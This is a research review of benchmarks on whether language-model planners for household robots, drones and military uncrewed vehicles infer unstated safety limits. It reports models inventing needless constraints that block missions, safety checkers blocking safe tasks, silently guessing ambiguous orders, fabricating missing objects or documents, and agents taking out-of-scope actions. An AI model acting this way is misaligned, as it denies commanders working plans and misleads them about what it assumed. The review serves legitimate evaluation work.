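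Newcomb and Ochoa describe nl2spec, a tool that makes inspection easier by showing which phrase of a requirement became which part of the formula and letting the user correct a single part. They also had each model explain its formula in ordinary language and found the explanations helpful. However, the model that reversed the arrow may well explain the rule it was supposed to write, so the commander could approve a wrong formula because its explanation describes the right rule.

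The larger problem is that people are poor at judging formal specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on rules in signal temporal logic for a simple game of capture the flag. For each set of rules, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

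Participants usually judged valid rules correctly, but when the rules permitted a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, which is the more dangerous mistake. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

The researchers showed some of the rules as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. They also looked at 25 earlier papers that called formal specifications interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

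The task was harder than checking a translation, because participants had to work out all the consequences of the rules in a game. Someone comparing one formula with one sentence would probably do better. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of people trained in formal methods, gives some support for that. According to Siu and colleagues, its participants tended to do well when translating LTL into English and made many more mistakes when translating English into LTL. They still misread some operators, including "until". The paper also points out that there is no safeguard when a user misunderstands a formula, because the software will apply the formula anyway.

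These results suggest that formulas are better suited to standing limits than to whole orders. Specialists can write and test a rule about clinics or permitted altitudes weeks before a mission, and the same rule then applies to every order. The commander's sentences arrive shortly before the vehicles leave, when there may be no specialist to check their translation into formulas. Showing the commander a formula such as G(danger → transmit) would add a step but do little to catch errors.

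## Whether models infer safety limits that nobody stated

No list of rules written in advance will cover everything a commander would object to. The hope is that a language model's learned common sense can cover the rest.

Researchers have tested this mostly in simulated homes. A robot receives an ordinary instruction, such as to cook noodles, without being told to turn off the stove afterward. Turning off the stove is an unstated constraint, like keeping the clinic entrance clear, but a much more familiar one.

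### Recognizing, noticing and acting

To stay within an unstated safety limit, a planner must recognize a hazard when asked about it, detect it without being asked while pursuing a goal, and change the plan to account for it.

People often know a safety limit but fail to notice when it applies, or notice and ignore it. Most drivers would agree, if asked, that nobody should park across a hospital entrance. A driver who is late and looking for a space may not notice the entrance, or may see it and park there anyway.

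Recognizing an unstated safety limit is the easiest ability to test, because a researcher can show the model a scene and ask a question. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the same model will write safe plans. Noticing a limit while planning is harder to measure, because a plan shows only what the model decided to do. Researchers mostly infer it by varying how much help the model gets and comparing the results.

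### Completing a task and completing it safely

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks. The model receives an instruction, pictures of the room from several cameras, a list of objects and a record of its earlier actions. It chooses one of 18 skills, such as opening or closing something. The simulator then carries out the skill and returns new pictures.

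Some risks are present from the start, such as a bottle of oil on the stove. Others appear only as the robot works. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate can't see that the plate is dirty until it opens the cabinet.

The researchers wrote each safety condition as a sentence and as a PDDL goal, and linked it to the step that makes it necessary. About a quarter of the conditions must hold before a risky step. For example, the plate must be clean before the apple goes on it, so a robot that wipes the plate afterward fails, even though the final scene looks fine. The rest require something after the step, such as turning off the stove.

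Lu and colleagues gave the models three levels of help. The lowest was a general sentence telling the model to consider possible hazards. At the middle level, the model had to list the risks first and then write a plan that dealt with them. The highest level supplied the exact safety conditions. These are the results for three of the strongest models:

| Model | Help in the prompt | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Safety conditions met |
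|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | List the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | Conditions supplied | 76.3% | 67.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | List the risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conditions supplied | 66.3% | 58.8% | 92.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General reminder | 76.3% | 38.8% | 65.6% |
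| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | List the risks first | 56.3% | 33.8% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conditions supplied | 83.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |

With just the general reminder, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, so more than half of the tasks it completed broke at least one safety condition.

Having GPT-4o list the risks first raised the safe share of its completed tasks from about 42% to 63%. But it also completed fewer tasks, so the share of all tasks it completed safely stayed at 33.8%. Across all the models, this prompt raised the share of safety conditions met by an average of 9.3 percentage points and lowered task completion by 9.4. Task completion fell much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this loss may shrink as models improve.

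Supplying the conditions doubled GPT-4o's rate of safe completion to 67.5%.

### Why the problem looks like noticing

The tasks, the robot and its skills were the same at every level of help. When GPT-4o was told the conditions, it met 91.2% of them, which suggests that it could obey the limits once it knew which ones applied. Telling it the conditions would have made little difference if it had been unable to clean a plate or had tended to skip safety steps to save time.

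Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe the hazards before planning, and it identified only 53.3% of them. Part of the problem was visual perception, since drawing boxes around the objects in the pictures raised the share of hazards that models identified by an average of 13.5 percentage points.

GPT-4o was weakest at precautions. With the general reminder, it met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky step but only 16.7% of those that had to hold before one. When the prompt supplied the conditions, it met at least 90% of both kinds. This suggests that a model could fail in the clinic example, where it must account for the entrance before the robot parks.

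However, a condition such as "the stove is off" reveals the remedy as well as the hazard. The improvement therefore shows that GPT-4o can follow a specific safety instruction, but not that it could work out a remedy for a hazard it had noticed by itself. Even the lowest level of help included a reminder about hazards, so the results probably overstate how much the models would notice without one.

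*SafeMind* (2025) reports a similar contrast using instructions paired with pictures. GPT-4o's plans were safe in 89.7% of cases when the instruction stated the limits. The plans were safe in 19.1% of cases when the instruction was harmless and the danger appeared only in the picture, such as a cat inside a microwave that the robot was told to turn on. The two groups contained different tasks, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison in *IS-Bench*, but the difference is very large.

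Models that miss a hazard still seem to report high confidence in their plans. In a preliminary experiment in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 stated its confidence in each step of its plans. Its average confidence was about 90% in the plans that human reviewers judged unsafe. Software that stops a plan only when the model is unsure would let most of these through.

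### Knowing about a hazard and leaving it there

In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) directly compared recognizing hazards with acting on them. They placed six kinds of hazard in 30 simulated kitchens. In one example, a robot has to wash a butter knife, but there is a phone in the sink.

The researchers tested each model in two roles. As a judge, it had to identify whether the scene contained a hazard and what the hazard was. As the robot's planner, it had to choose the next action, and only the action that removed the hazard counted as a success. They ran both tests with pictures alone and with an added text description of the objects and their states.

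| Model | Recognized, pictures only | Dealt with, pictures only | Recognized, with description | Dealt with, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 33.1% | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 35.1% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 39.5% | 7.3% | 60.8% | 12.3% |

The best model recognized 92.5% of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1%. The researchers tested it on only 100 examples because of cost, so its scores are less precise than the other models' scores.

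The planners' list of possible subgoals included "Remove Hazard", and the prompt showed them how to deal with a different kind of hazard. They also received a correct history of earlier actions at every step, so their mistakes could not build up. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues regard these conditions as a best case and expect a wider gap in the real world.

The gap between recognizing a hazard and dealing with it depended heavily on the type of hazard. With descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized and dealt with every fire hazard, typically an unattended stove. It recognized 76.5% of fall and trip hazards but dealt with only 11.8%.

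General weakness at planning does not explain the failures. Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time when no hazard was present. When the models failed to deal with a hazard, they mostly carried on with the assigned task.

To find out whether the models were failing to recognize hazards or failing to act on them, the researchers passed the judge's answer to the planner. For misused appliances, this raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's success rate from 0.7% to 71.1%, which suggests that it could plan a safe response once the hazard was pointed out. But its average over all six kinds of hazard rose only from 19.7% to 32.5%, although the judge had recognized 57.2% of the hazards, and it did worse on fire hazards than before.

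Failing to notice hazards is a large part of the problem but not all of it, because a planner can receive a correct warning and still not act on it. This fits the gap in the *IS-Bench* argument, since the judge named the hazard but did not necessarily give the remedy. The comparison covered only open-weight models, so stronger models might make better use of a warning.

Nearly all of the judges also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had put none. A planner that acted on every such report would obey many limits with no basis in the scene.

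### Many hazards at once

Most of these tests involve one or two hazards at a time, but a road through a village has more. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) contains 243 household tasks, with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards per scene. The model receives a complete and accurate text description of the scene, so errors in perception can't explain its mistakes.

In one task, the robot has to microwave a slice of potato on a plate. The microwave already contains a metal spoon and a plate with a metal knife on it. Another plate is metal, one potato has expired, and some dishes are dirty. Afterward, the robot must leave the appliances off and the cabinet and fridge closed. Every task has at least one safe solution.

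The researchers also had the models judge 1,000 single actions as safe or unsafe. The table compares the models' results on that recognition test with their planning results, first with only ordinary examples in the prompt and then with the most effective combination of safety help.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognized when asked | Tasks completed safely, no safety help | Tasks completed safely, best help |
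|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 16.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

The help consisted of worked examples of safe plans, plus guidelines summarizing the hazards in the test. Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 did best when they also checked their own plans for hazards and revised them before the simulator ran them.

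Gemini 3 Pro's headline score of 78.2% came with guidelines that already stated the safety limits in general terms. Its score of 35.8% without any safety help better measures whether a model infers limits that nobody stated. Even without that help, it completed 93.4% of the tasks, so most of its failures were tasks it completed unsafely.

Gemini 3 Pro's 35.8% understates how well it handled individual hazards, because errors add up over many hazards as they do over many steps. A planner that independently avoided each of 12 hazards 92% of the time would break no limits in only 37% of its plans. Gemini 3 Pro probably avoided a smaller share of the hazards it met, since a plan doesn't run into every potential hazard. Still, a commander would judge a mission in much the same way as the 35.8% does, because respecting eleven limits would not make up for a robot blocking the clinic.

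Reviewing the plan lowered task completion here too. GPT-5 mini fell from 79.8% to 60.9%, while Gemini 3 Pro, the stronger model, fell only from 93.8% to 90.1%. *IS-Bench* also found a smaller drop for the stronger model.

Across the nine models, about two thirds of the unsafe tasks involved a hazard during the task. Gemini 3 Pro, after reviewing its plans, instead failed mostly by leaving something unsafe at the end, such as an open cabinet or a running appliance. Huang, Ding and colleagues also found that unsafe final states were much more common than unsafe steps in SafePlan-Bench, their set of 2,027 household tasks. A planner based on GPT-4 produced safe plans for 83.25% of those tasks, including some that would not have completed the task.

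The final state also matters for vehicles. A ground robot could watch the road all afternoon without causing problems, then stop permanently on the track that ambulances use.

### Refusing a dangerous order is a different skill

Many safety tests use instructions that are dangerous in themselves, and their results seem to conflict. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave 300 detailed dangerous instructions, such as to break a vase, to nine robot planning systems running on GPT-4. The best system refused 10% of them, and five refused none. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on openly harmful commands, and all but the smallest model refused 83% to 99% of them.

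Some of the models in the second study were newer, but the difference in what the models were asked to do probably matters more. Son and colleagues asked each model to accept or refuse a command, which tests whether it can recognize danger. Yin and colleagues asked the systems to plan the task and did not mention safety in the prompt, so the systems had to notice the danger themselves.

Wording also affected how often systems refused. Yin and colleagues described the same danger at four levels, from a concrete action, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on, to a general phrase such as "causing harm to property". One system, which reasons before each step, refused 19% of the most concrete versions and 48% of the most general ones. The word "harm" seems to have helped it recognize the danger. An officer's order won't contain such a clue, because the officer doesn't intend the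 harm. For example, a robot ordered to observe a road might stop where it obstructs a clinic.

Refusing wouldn't help in that case, because the order is legitimate and the robot should carry it out without causing harm. Son and colleagues also tested harmless instructions in risky situations, such as toasting a sandwich that is still in a flammable wrapper. Every model correctly accepted these instructions, but the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a complete and safe plan for only 44.75% of them. The usual mistake was to leave out a necessary step, such as removing the wrapper. About a fifth of o1's failures were errors in the planning language, which are weak evidence of whether it recognized the danger.

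### Whether newer models do better

The models in these studies range from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. *IS-Bench* and *SafeMind* cover GPT-4o and competing models from the first half of 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the strongest model in *SafetyALFRED*. *CAPSafe* has the newest models, but even those date from 2025 and are old by late 2026.

Scores from different tests can't show a trend because the tasks and scoring rules differ. Within *CAPSafe*, Gemini 3 Pro completed tasks safely without help more than twice as often as GPT-4.1. But Yin and colleagues found that changing the language model made little difference to how often a system rejected dangerous instructions, and that the system's design mattered more.

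Current models are probably better at inferring unstated safety limits than the published figures suggest, since they have improved so much at related work such as translating instructions into logic. But better recognition alone won't make them act safely. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 99.2% of unsafe actions when asked, yet completed only about a third of the tasks safely without help.

### From kitchens to roads

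Results from household tasks probably overstate how well models would infer unstated limits in military tasks. Almost everyone agrees that a stove should be off when nobody is cooking, and people have often written about it, but a commander's unstated limits depend on the place, the unit and the commander. A model can infer from general knowledge that patients need to get into a clinic, but not that a particular clinic receives them through the back gate, or that the commander promised the village elders to keep robots off the square.

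Safety precautions are also more likely to conflict with the task in the field than in a kitchen. Turning off a stove rarely interferes with making dinner, but keeping a robot away from a clinic entrance might mean giving up the best place to watch the road. If models tend to put an assigned task ahead of a hazard in a kitchen, they are unlikely to be more careful when there is a deadline and a convoy is involved. Other people also move around outdoors, but the *IS-Bench* simulator includes only changes that the robot causes.

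The outdoor task may be easier in other ways. Many household remedies require extra steps, and leaving out a step was the most common error in the tests by Son and colleagues. Keeping an entrance clear may only require a different parking spot. The clinic is also labelled on a map, so the model doesn't have to identify it in a picture. Text descriptions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition of kitchen hazards from 52.5% to 92.5%, and a good map might help in the same way. The model loses that advantage if the clinic is too new to be on the map, such as a tent put up last week.

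Some evidence comes from drones, though it is old. *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024) tested models by having them write control code for more than 400 instructions and running the code in a simulator. Some instructions were deliberate attacks. Others broke US aviation rules, for example by flying in a no-drone zone or over people. A third group contained dangers that a user might overlook, which is the closest match to an unstated constraint.

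Adding safety examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score for recognizing and avoiding dangerous instructions from 12.5% to 87.2%. Neither the examples nor an instruction to think step by step about harm helped much with the overlooked dangers. For example, one instruction was to take off, fly above a car and land. It doesn't sound hostile, but the drone will land on the car if it descends straight down from where it stopped.

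Models that wrote better drone code also tended to be less safe in this test. This may partly be an artifact, because code that doesn't run can't crash a drone. The models were also small or early, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so their scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. The difficulty with innocent-sounding instructions is more likely to persist in current models, because the household studies found it in much stronger ones.

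*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to the laws of war. It simulates language models making military decisions for nations, and measures how often they choose civilian targets and how much civilian harm they tolerate. Those decisions are about whom to attack, which is very different from deciding where a robot should park. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys safety research on robots whose models turn images and language directly into movements. It discusses six areas of use, including driving, homes and outdoor work, but has no separate category for military use.

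None of these tests checks whether a planner given an ordinary military order keeps an uncrewed vehicle away from a protected site that the order doesn't mention. They also don't test whether the planner follows rules of engagement, the directives that set out when and how a force may use its weapons. So far, the only evidence of how well models infer unstated limits comes from kitchen tasks and a few hundred drone instructions.

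### The three abilities at the clinic

The plan sketched earlier for the example order put the ground robot near the bridge and clear of the clinic entrance. Choosing that position required all three abilities, and each would need its own test.

| Ability | How to test it | What the household results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Show the model the map and ask whether the robot may stop across the clinic entrance | Usually right, with some objections to harmless places |
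| Noticing | Give the model only the order and the map, and look for the clinic in its reasoning | Unreliable, especially on a crowded map |
| Acting | Check where the plan puts the robot | Least reliable when the entrance has the best view of the road |

A model can easily pass the last test by luck. If the best view is somewhere else, a model that never considered the clinic will still leave the entrance clear. A fair test needs two maps that are identical except for the label on one building, which is "clinic" on one map and "warehouse" on the other. On both maps, the best view should be from that building's entrance. If the robot parks in the same place on both, the label did not affect the plan. *SafeMind* uses a similar method, pairing one instruction with a safe picture and a dangerous one.

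The test should also include a change of plan. Suppose the tree falls at 1700 and the ground robot has to move to see the blocked stretch. The model may have accounted for the entrance when it chose the first parking spot, but overlook it when choosing a second spot in response to the tree. Neither the order nor the first plan records that the entrance mattered, so the model has to infer this again.

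Models are much better at recognizing a safety problem when asked about it than at noticing it unprompted, so software could ask the model a direct question about each planned stop before the robot moves, such as who might need to get past. In *CAPSafe*, reviewing the plan helped the strongest models. But when Yin and colleagues put a similar check by GPT-4 between the planner and the robot, it blocked many safe tasks and did almost nothing for long tasks with hidden risks. On the north road, too many false alarms could leave the convoy unwatched, or send the commander many questions despite an order to keep radio traffic low.

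Writing down more of the limits works better. *SafeMind* describes a planner that looks up relevant entries in a list of 300 plain-language safety rules and checks its plan at several stages. With GPT-4o, it raised the rate of safe plans from 19.1% to 72.8% when the danger was visible only in the picture, and it still did just as well on safe tasks. The rules came from the same collection of tasks as the test, though not from the test tasks themselves, so a list written for one region might help less in another.

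People still have to write out what they want in such a list, but it is much easier to write than a formal specification. An officer could add "do not stop where patients or ambulances enter a medical building" without knowing formal logic, and the model would only have to work out that the rule applies to this clinic. Relying on the model even to make that connection would be reckless for a legally protected site. The unit can instead mark the entrance on the map as closed to vehicles and have the validator enforce the closure.

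## Constraints and facts that models invent

Besides overlooking things the commander wanted, such as the clinic, a model can add things the commander did not want. It has to add times, places and limits to turn two sentences into a full plan, and some of these additions may be useless limits or false information.

### Five ways to misread an order

Suppose the unit in the example order may fly up to 300 meters, and a ridge hides the north road from any drone below 150 meters. A model that expands the order could make any of these errors:

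| Error | What the model does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a constraint | Applies a civil altitude ceiling of 120 meters, which does not bind this unit | The quadcopters can't see the road |
| Inventing an object or fact | Sends the ground robot to a watchtower near the bridge, where there is no watchtower | The robot looks for it or stops |
| Silently settling an ambiguity | Assumes that the convoy is on the north road and doesn't mention the other reading | The cameras may face the wrong way |
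| Dropping a stated condition | Has both quadcopters stream video throughout | Radio traffic is high from the first minute |
| Changing a condition's strength | Turns "low" radio traffic into none | The commander never hears about the fallen tree |

A model can make a condition stronger or weaker. If the commander had written "avoid the village", a model might turn this into "never enter the village" and rule out the only way around the tree. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that turn written planning problems into mathematics, gives an example of weakening, in which "exactly two" becomes "at most two".

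Whether an order is ambiguous depends on what the reader already knows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its text and the available context don't determine a single course of action. By that definition, the example order is clear to a lieutenant who knows the convoy's route but underspecified for a model that doesn't. The model has to choose an interpretation to act, but it is wrong to present that interpretation as part of the order.

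A guess about the world is also acceptable if the plan treats it as one. SPINE's plan, for example, sent the robot to look for a boat near the dock. If SPINE had told the user that a boat was there, it would have invented a fact.

### Why an invented limit looks prudent

Invented constraints are easy to miss because they look like careful staff work. Reviewers tend to look for dangers that a plan ignores, and an extra limit such as "remain below 120 meters for safety" seems only to make the vehicles more cautious. If the limit reaches the validator, the software will enforce it like any other rule.

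With the ceiling in place, the quadcopters take off on time, obey every limit and return safely, but the mission fails because their 80 minutes of video show only a hillside.

The ban on flying within a kilometer of the clinic does similar damage. If the clinic stands beside a straight road, the ban closes two kilometers of it to the drones. A convoy moving at 30 km/h takes four minutes to cover that distance, and an enemy who notices the gap has all afternoon to prepare for the convoy.

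Each limit rules out some plans, and several mild limits together can rule out every plan that would have worked. The commander then gets a poor plan or none, and may not learn which limits caused this.

A missing limit is more likely to be noticed than an invented one. People complain when a robot parks across a clinic entrance because the model left out a rule against it. An invented altitude limit can keep a drone too low to see anything, but its lack of reports looks normal because a drone that is working properly also has nothing to report on most days.

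### Planning with objects that aren't there

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models put nonexistent objects into plans for household robots. Each model received a task and a text list of the objects in the scene, with their possible states. It had to return goals, such as "the book is on the shelf", in a formal notation for other software to carry out.

The researchers took tasks from two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and made the task and the scene conflict in four ways:

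- They mentioned irrelevant objects that were not in the scene, for example by telling the robot not to bump into a printer when there was no printer.
- They removed an object that the task needed.
- They gave the objects in the scene different names, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that nothing the task needed was there.

This produced 2,574 prompts, which were given to 12 models. The table shows how often six of the models included the absent objects, or the old names of renamed ones, in their VirtualHome goals.

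| Model | Irrelevant object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Whole scene replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 50.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0% | 46.7% | 21.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.5% | 36.6% | 27.4% | 66.5% |

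The stronger models mostly ignored irrelevant objects, but all six made plans that used objects the task needed and the scene lacked. When the tasks and scenes matched, 1.0% of the objects GPT-4o mentioned were absent from the scene. The share rose to 36.8% when the researchers replaced the scene.

A plan could avoid naming missing objects and still not make sense. Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many of the answers that named no missing object refused the task or returned an empty plan. When the whole scene was replaced, the share was 73.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When only a needed object was removed, the shares fell to 20.0%, 5.7% and 9.1%, respectively. Many of the remaining plans misused the objects that were available, as when one model, told to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, turned on the shower.

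A validator that compares names with the map would reject the washing machine but accept the shower, because only the shower is on the map. On the north road, a model making the same kind of mistake would fail to find the bridge on its map and send the ground robot to a culvert instead.

The models did much better in BEHAVIOR. When the whole scene was replaced, GPT-4o referred to missing objects 9.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers attribute the difference partly to wording, because BEHAVIOR's tasks state which object goes where, while a VirtualHome task such as writing an email leaves the model to work out that it needs a computer and a keyboard. A short military order is more like the VirtualHome task in that it leaves such details unstated.

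Telling a model about its mistake helped only partly. Three small models received a list of the missing objects and tried again. When the whole scene had been replaced, those objects still appeared 25% to 42% of the time, down from 66% to 71%.

These rates probably overstate the problem for a well-designed robot. The models had to return goals and could not choose to search, which is often the right response when a map may be incomplete. Requiring an empty plan is also strict when only one of several objects is missing. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The tests covered only written goals, so they don't show what a robot would have done.

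### Leaving out or misreading part of a request

In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) studied a broader failure called intent hallucination, in which a model's answer departs from the request even if everything in it is true. The model may omit part of the request, or misinterpret it by responding to something the request doesn't contain. Their study is about written answers, not robots.

Their example of an omission is a request for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the world. GPT-4o included Ferdinand Magellan and remarked that he was born in Portugal. The researchers often saw models acknowledge that an answer might not fit and give it anyway.

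One study tested seven models on samples from a new set of 20,068 requests. To test for omissions, it asked for fact lists, stories and poems that had to meet several conditions. GPT-4o met every condition in 49% of the fact lists, 38% of the stories and 40% of the poems. Success rates usually fell when a request had more than four conditions.

In a test for misinterpretation, models had to compare or evaluate several documents, one of which was missing. The right response was to point out the gap or decline. GPT-4o gave a fully correct response only 6% to 12% of the time, depending on the task, and no model exceeded 29% on any task. Some models changed the task, without saying so, to one they could do with the remaining documents. Others wrote the missing document, sometimes saying that it was hypothetical. That label would matter a great deal to a commander, because an assumption is easy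 to correct when it is marked as one.

Fact-checking would have missed many of these errors. Depending on topic and difficulty, 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's flawed fact lists contained no false statements. Similarly, a plan for the north road can include only real places and correct distances but still fail to account for the limit on radio traffic.

The scores are low partly because some of the writing tasks, such as poems with a fixed number of words per line, were awkward for language models. Hao and colleagues also tested no models that reason at length before answering. Newer models would probably omit less. But the missing documents resemble a short order more closely, and later work on software agents suggests that models still fill such gaps.

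### What agents do with unclear instructions

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from agents that write code and operate computers rather than from robotics. Like a vehicle planner, these agents turn a request into actions, but they rarely face an enemy or a low battery.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents settle ambiguity. The test covered 69 routine software operations, such as deleting an old branch of a project, with 32 versions of each instruction. Some versions named one exact target, while others used phrases such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates. When the target was exact and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest wording, this fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on a wrong target 75.1% of the time.

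The agents were hardly more cautious when the stakes were higher. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems. Some of the models Ji and colleagues used were small, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best current models may be more careful. The order "Watch the north road" doesn't specify which stretch of road, much as "the old one" doesn't specify the target, and the agents in the study usually picked a plausible candidate.

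In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested missing goals separately from missing limits. They gave 48 computer tasks to 20 combinations of models and agent software, first with full instructions and then with different parts made vague or left out. They always scored the agents against the original goal and limits, including those the agents had not received.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the limits | Did both |
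|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal left out | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Limits made vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits left out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that isn't given the goal usually fails to finish, and the user notices. When the limits are missing instead, it finishes as often as it does with complete instructions, but in this test every finished task broke at least one limit. Some of the missing limits may have been impossible to guess, so the 0.0% doesn't necessarily show a lack of common sense. Huang and colleagues compared each system with its own results on complete instructions, not with what a person could have inferred.

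Agents also do things that nobody requested. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that removing the statement of what the agent was authorized to do raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents working on system tasks created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs. These agents assumed permissions rather than inventing limits, so the coding studies give little evidence of how often a model would ground a drone unnecessarily.

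### Likely causes

Some of the invented limits probably come from training text. Much of what people write about small drones concerns civilian flying, so a model has probably seen the civil altitude ceiling far more often than any unit's airspace orders. In a related example from *HEAL*, when both the washing machine and the soap were missing from a laundry scene, models tended to put back the washing machine but not the soap. The researchers think this is because text so often mentions laundry and washing machines together.

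Another likely cause is that developers train models to be helpful, and a plan with gaps looks unhelpful. In the reasoning that two small models produced before answering, Chakraborty and colleagues found passages that noted the washing machine was not on the list, concluded that the task implied one, and included it. Longer reasoning may not fix this and could make it worse. When the whole scene had been replaced, Gemini 2.5 Flash put missing objects into its goals 61.9% of the time with reasoning turned on and 47.1% with it turned off, though this is only one model.

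Models can also recognize a gap without acting on it, much as they can recognize a hazard and leave it in place. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research in which models often identified an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answered as if there were none.

The output format can force a model to invent a value. If every flight task must include an altitude, a model that wasn't given one has to make one up, and 120 meters is a natural choice. The best evidence for this comes from medical research software. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested nine language models on 174 requests that each lacked a value the software required. Depending on the model and its settings, the agents invented the missing value in up to 62.1% of cases. The rate was 27.6% even with the setting that was most accurate overall.

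Tzanis and Klontzas then built agents that write no text. Ordinary code turns each field into a multiple-choice question, with options taken from the request and the software's documentation, plus "not specified". A model picks an option, and if a required value is missing, the program asks the user for it. These agents handled 86% to 94% of the incomplete requests correctly and made 10,888 calls without inventing any content, though they sometimes chose the wrong option. The language models in the comparison were small enough to run on one graphics card, so larger ones might invent less.

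An agent that can only fill in a fixed form can't invent an altitude ceiling, but it also can't keep a clinic entrance clear unless someone has made that an option. A reasonable compromise is to restrict the fields where a wrong number is dangerous, such as altitudes and boundaries, and let the model write freely in a separate list of assumptions.

### Counting additions and omissions

A single accuracy score would not show whether a planner omits limits or invents them. In a better method, people who have not yet seen the model's plan list the constraints that a good plan should contain. They label each one as stated in the order or reasonably implied by the order, its context and the applicable rules. Anything in the plan that fits neither label is unsupported.

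For the example order, the result might look like this:

| Constraint | Label | In the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the north road | Stated | Yes | Correct |
| Keep radio traffic low | Stated | Yes | Correct |
| Warn early enough for the convoy to react | Reasonably implied | Yes | Correct |
| Stay out of the convoy's way | Reasonably implied | Yes | Correct |
| Keep the clinic entrance clear | Reasonably implied | Yes | Correct |
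| Keep watching until the convoy reaches the bridge | Reasonably implied | No | Omission |
| Fly no higher than 120 meters | Unsupported | Yes | Addition |
| Do not fly within a kilometer of the clinic | Unsupported | Yes | Addition |

*Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025), a study of models that write optimization problems, uses two standard measures for such counts:

    precision = correct constraints in the plan / all constraints in the plan
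    recall = correct constraints in the plan / all constraints it should contain

Invented constraints lower a plan's precision, and omitted ones lower its recall. Here the plan contains seven constraints, five of them correct, so its precision is 5/7, or 71%. It should have contained six, so its recall is 5/6, or 83%. A planner that invented ten more constraints would have the same recall and might still do well on a test that counted only missed hazards.

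The constraint-by-constraint score that Hao and colleagues devised doesn't penalize invented constraints. The score is the total importance of the constraints an answer meets, divided by the total importance of all the constraints in the request, times ten. An answer that meets every constraint and also obeys two invented ones still scores ten. The score matched human grades much more closely than a model's overall judgment did, with a mean squared error of 0.50 against 4.72. But the human graders worked from the same lists of constraints, so this agreement doesn't show that the lists were right.

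Scorers need a separate rule for when a model makes a constraint stricter or looser. Otherwise, they might count a change from "low" to "no" radio traffic as both an omission and an addition. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses logic to distinguish the two in optimization problems. A constraint is missing if the new version permits something that the original forbids, and additional if the new version forbids something that the original permits. By this rule, radio silence is an addition, and "at most two" in place of "exactly two" is an omission.

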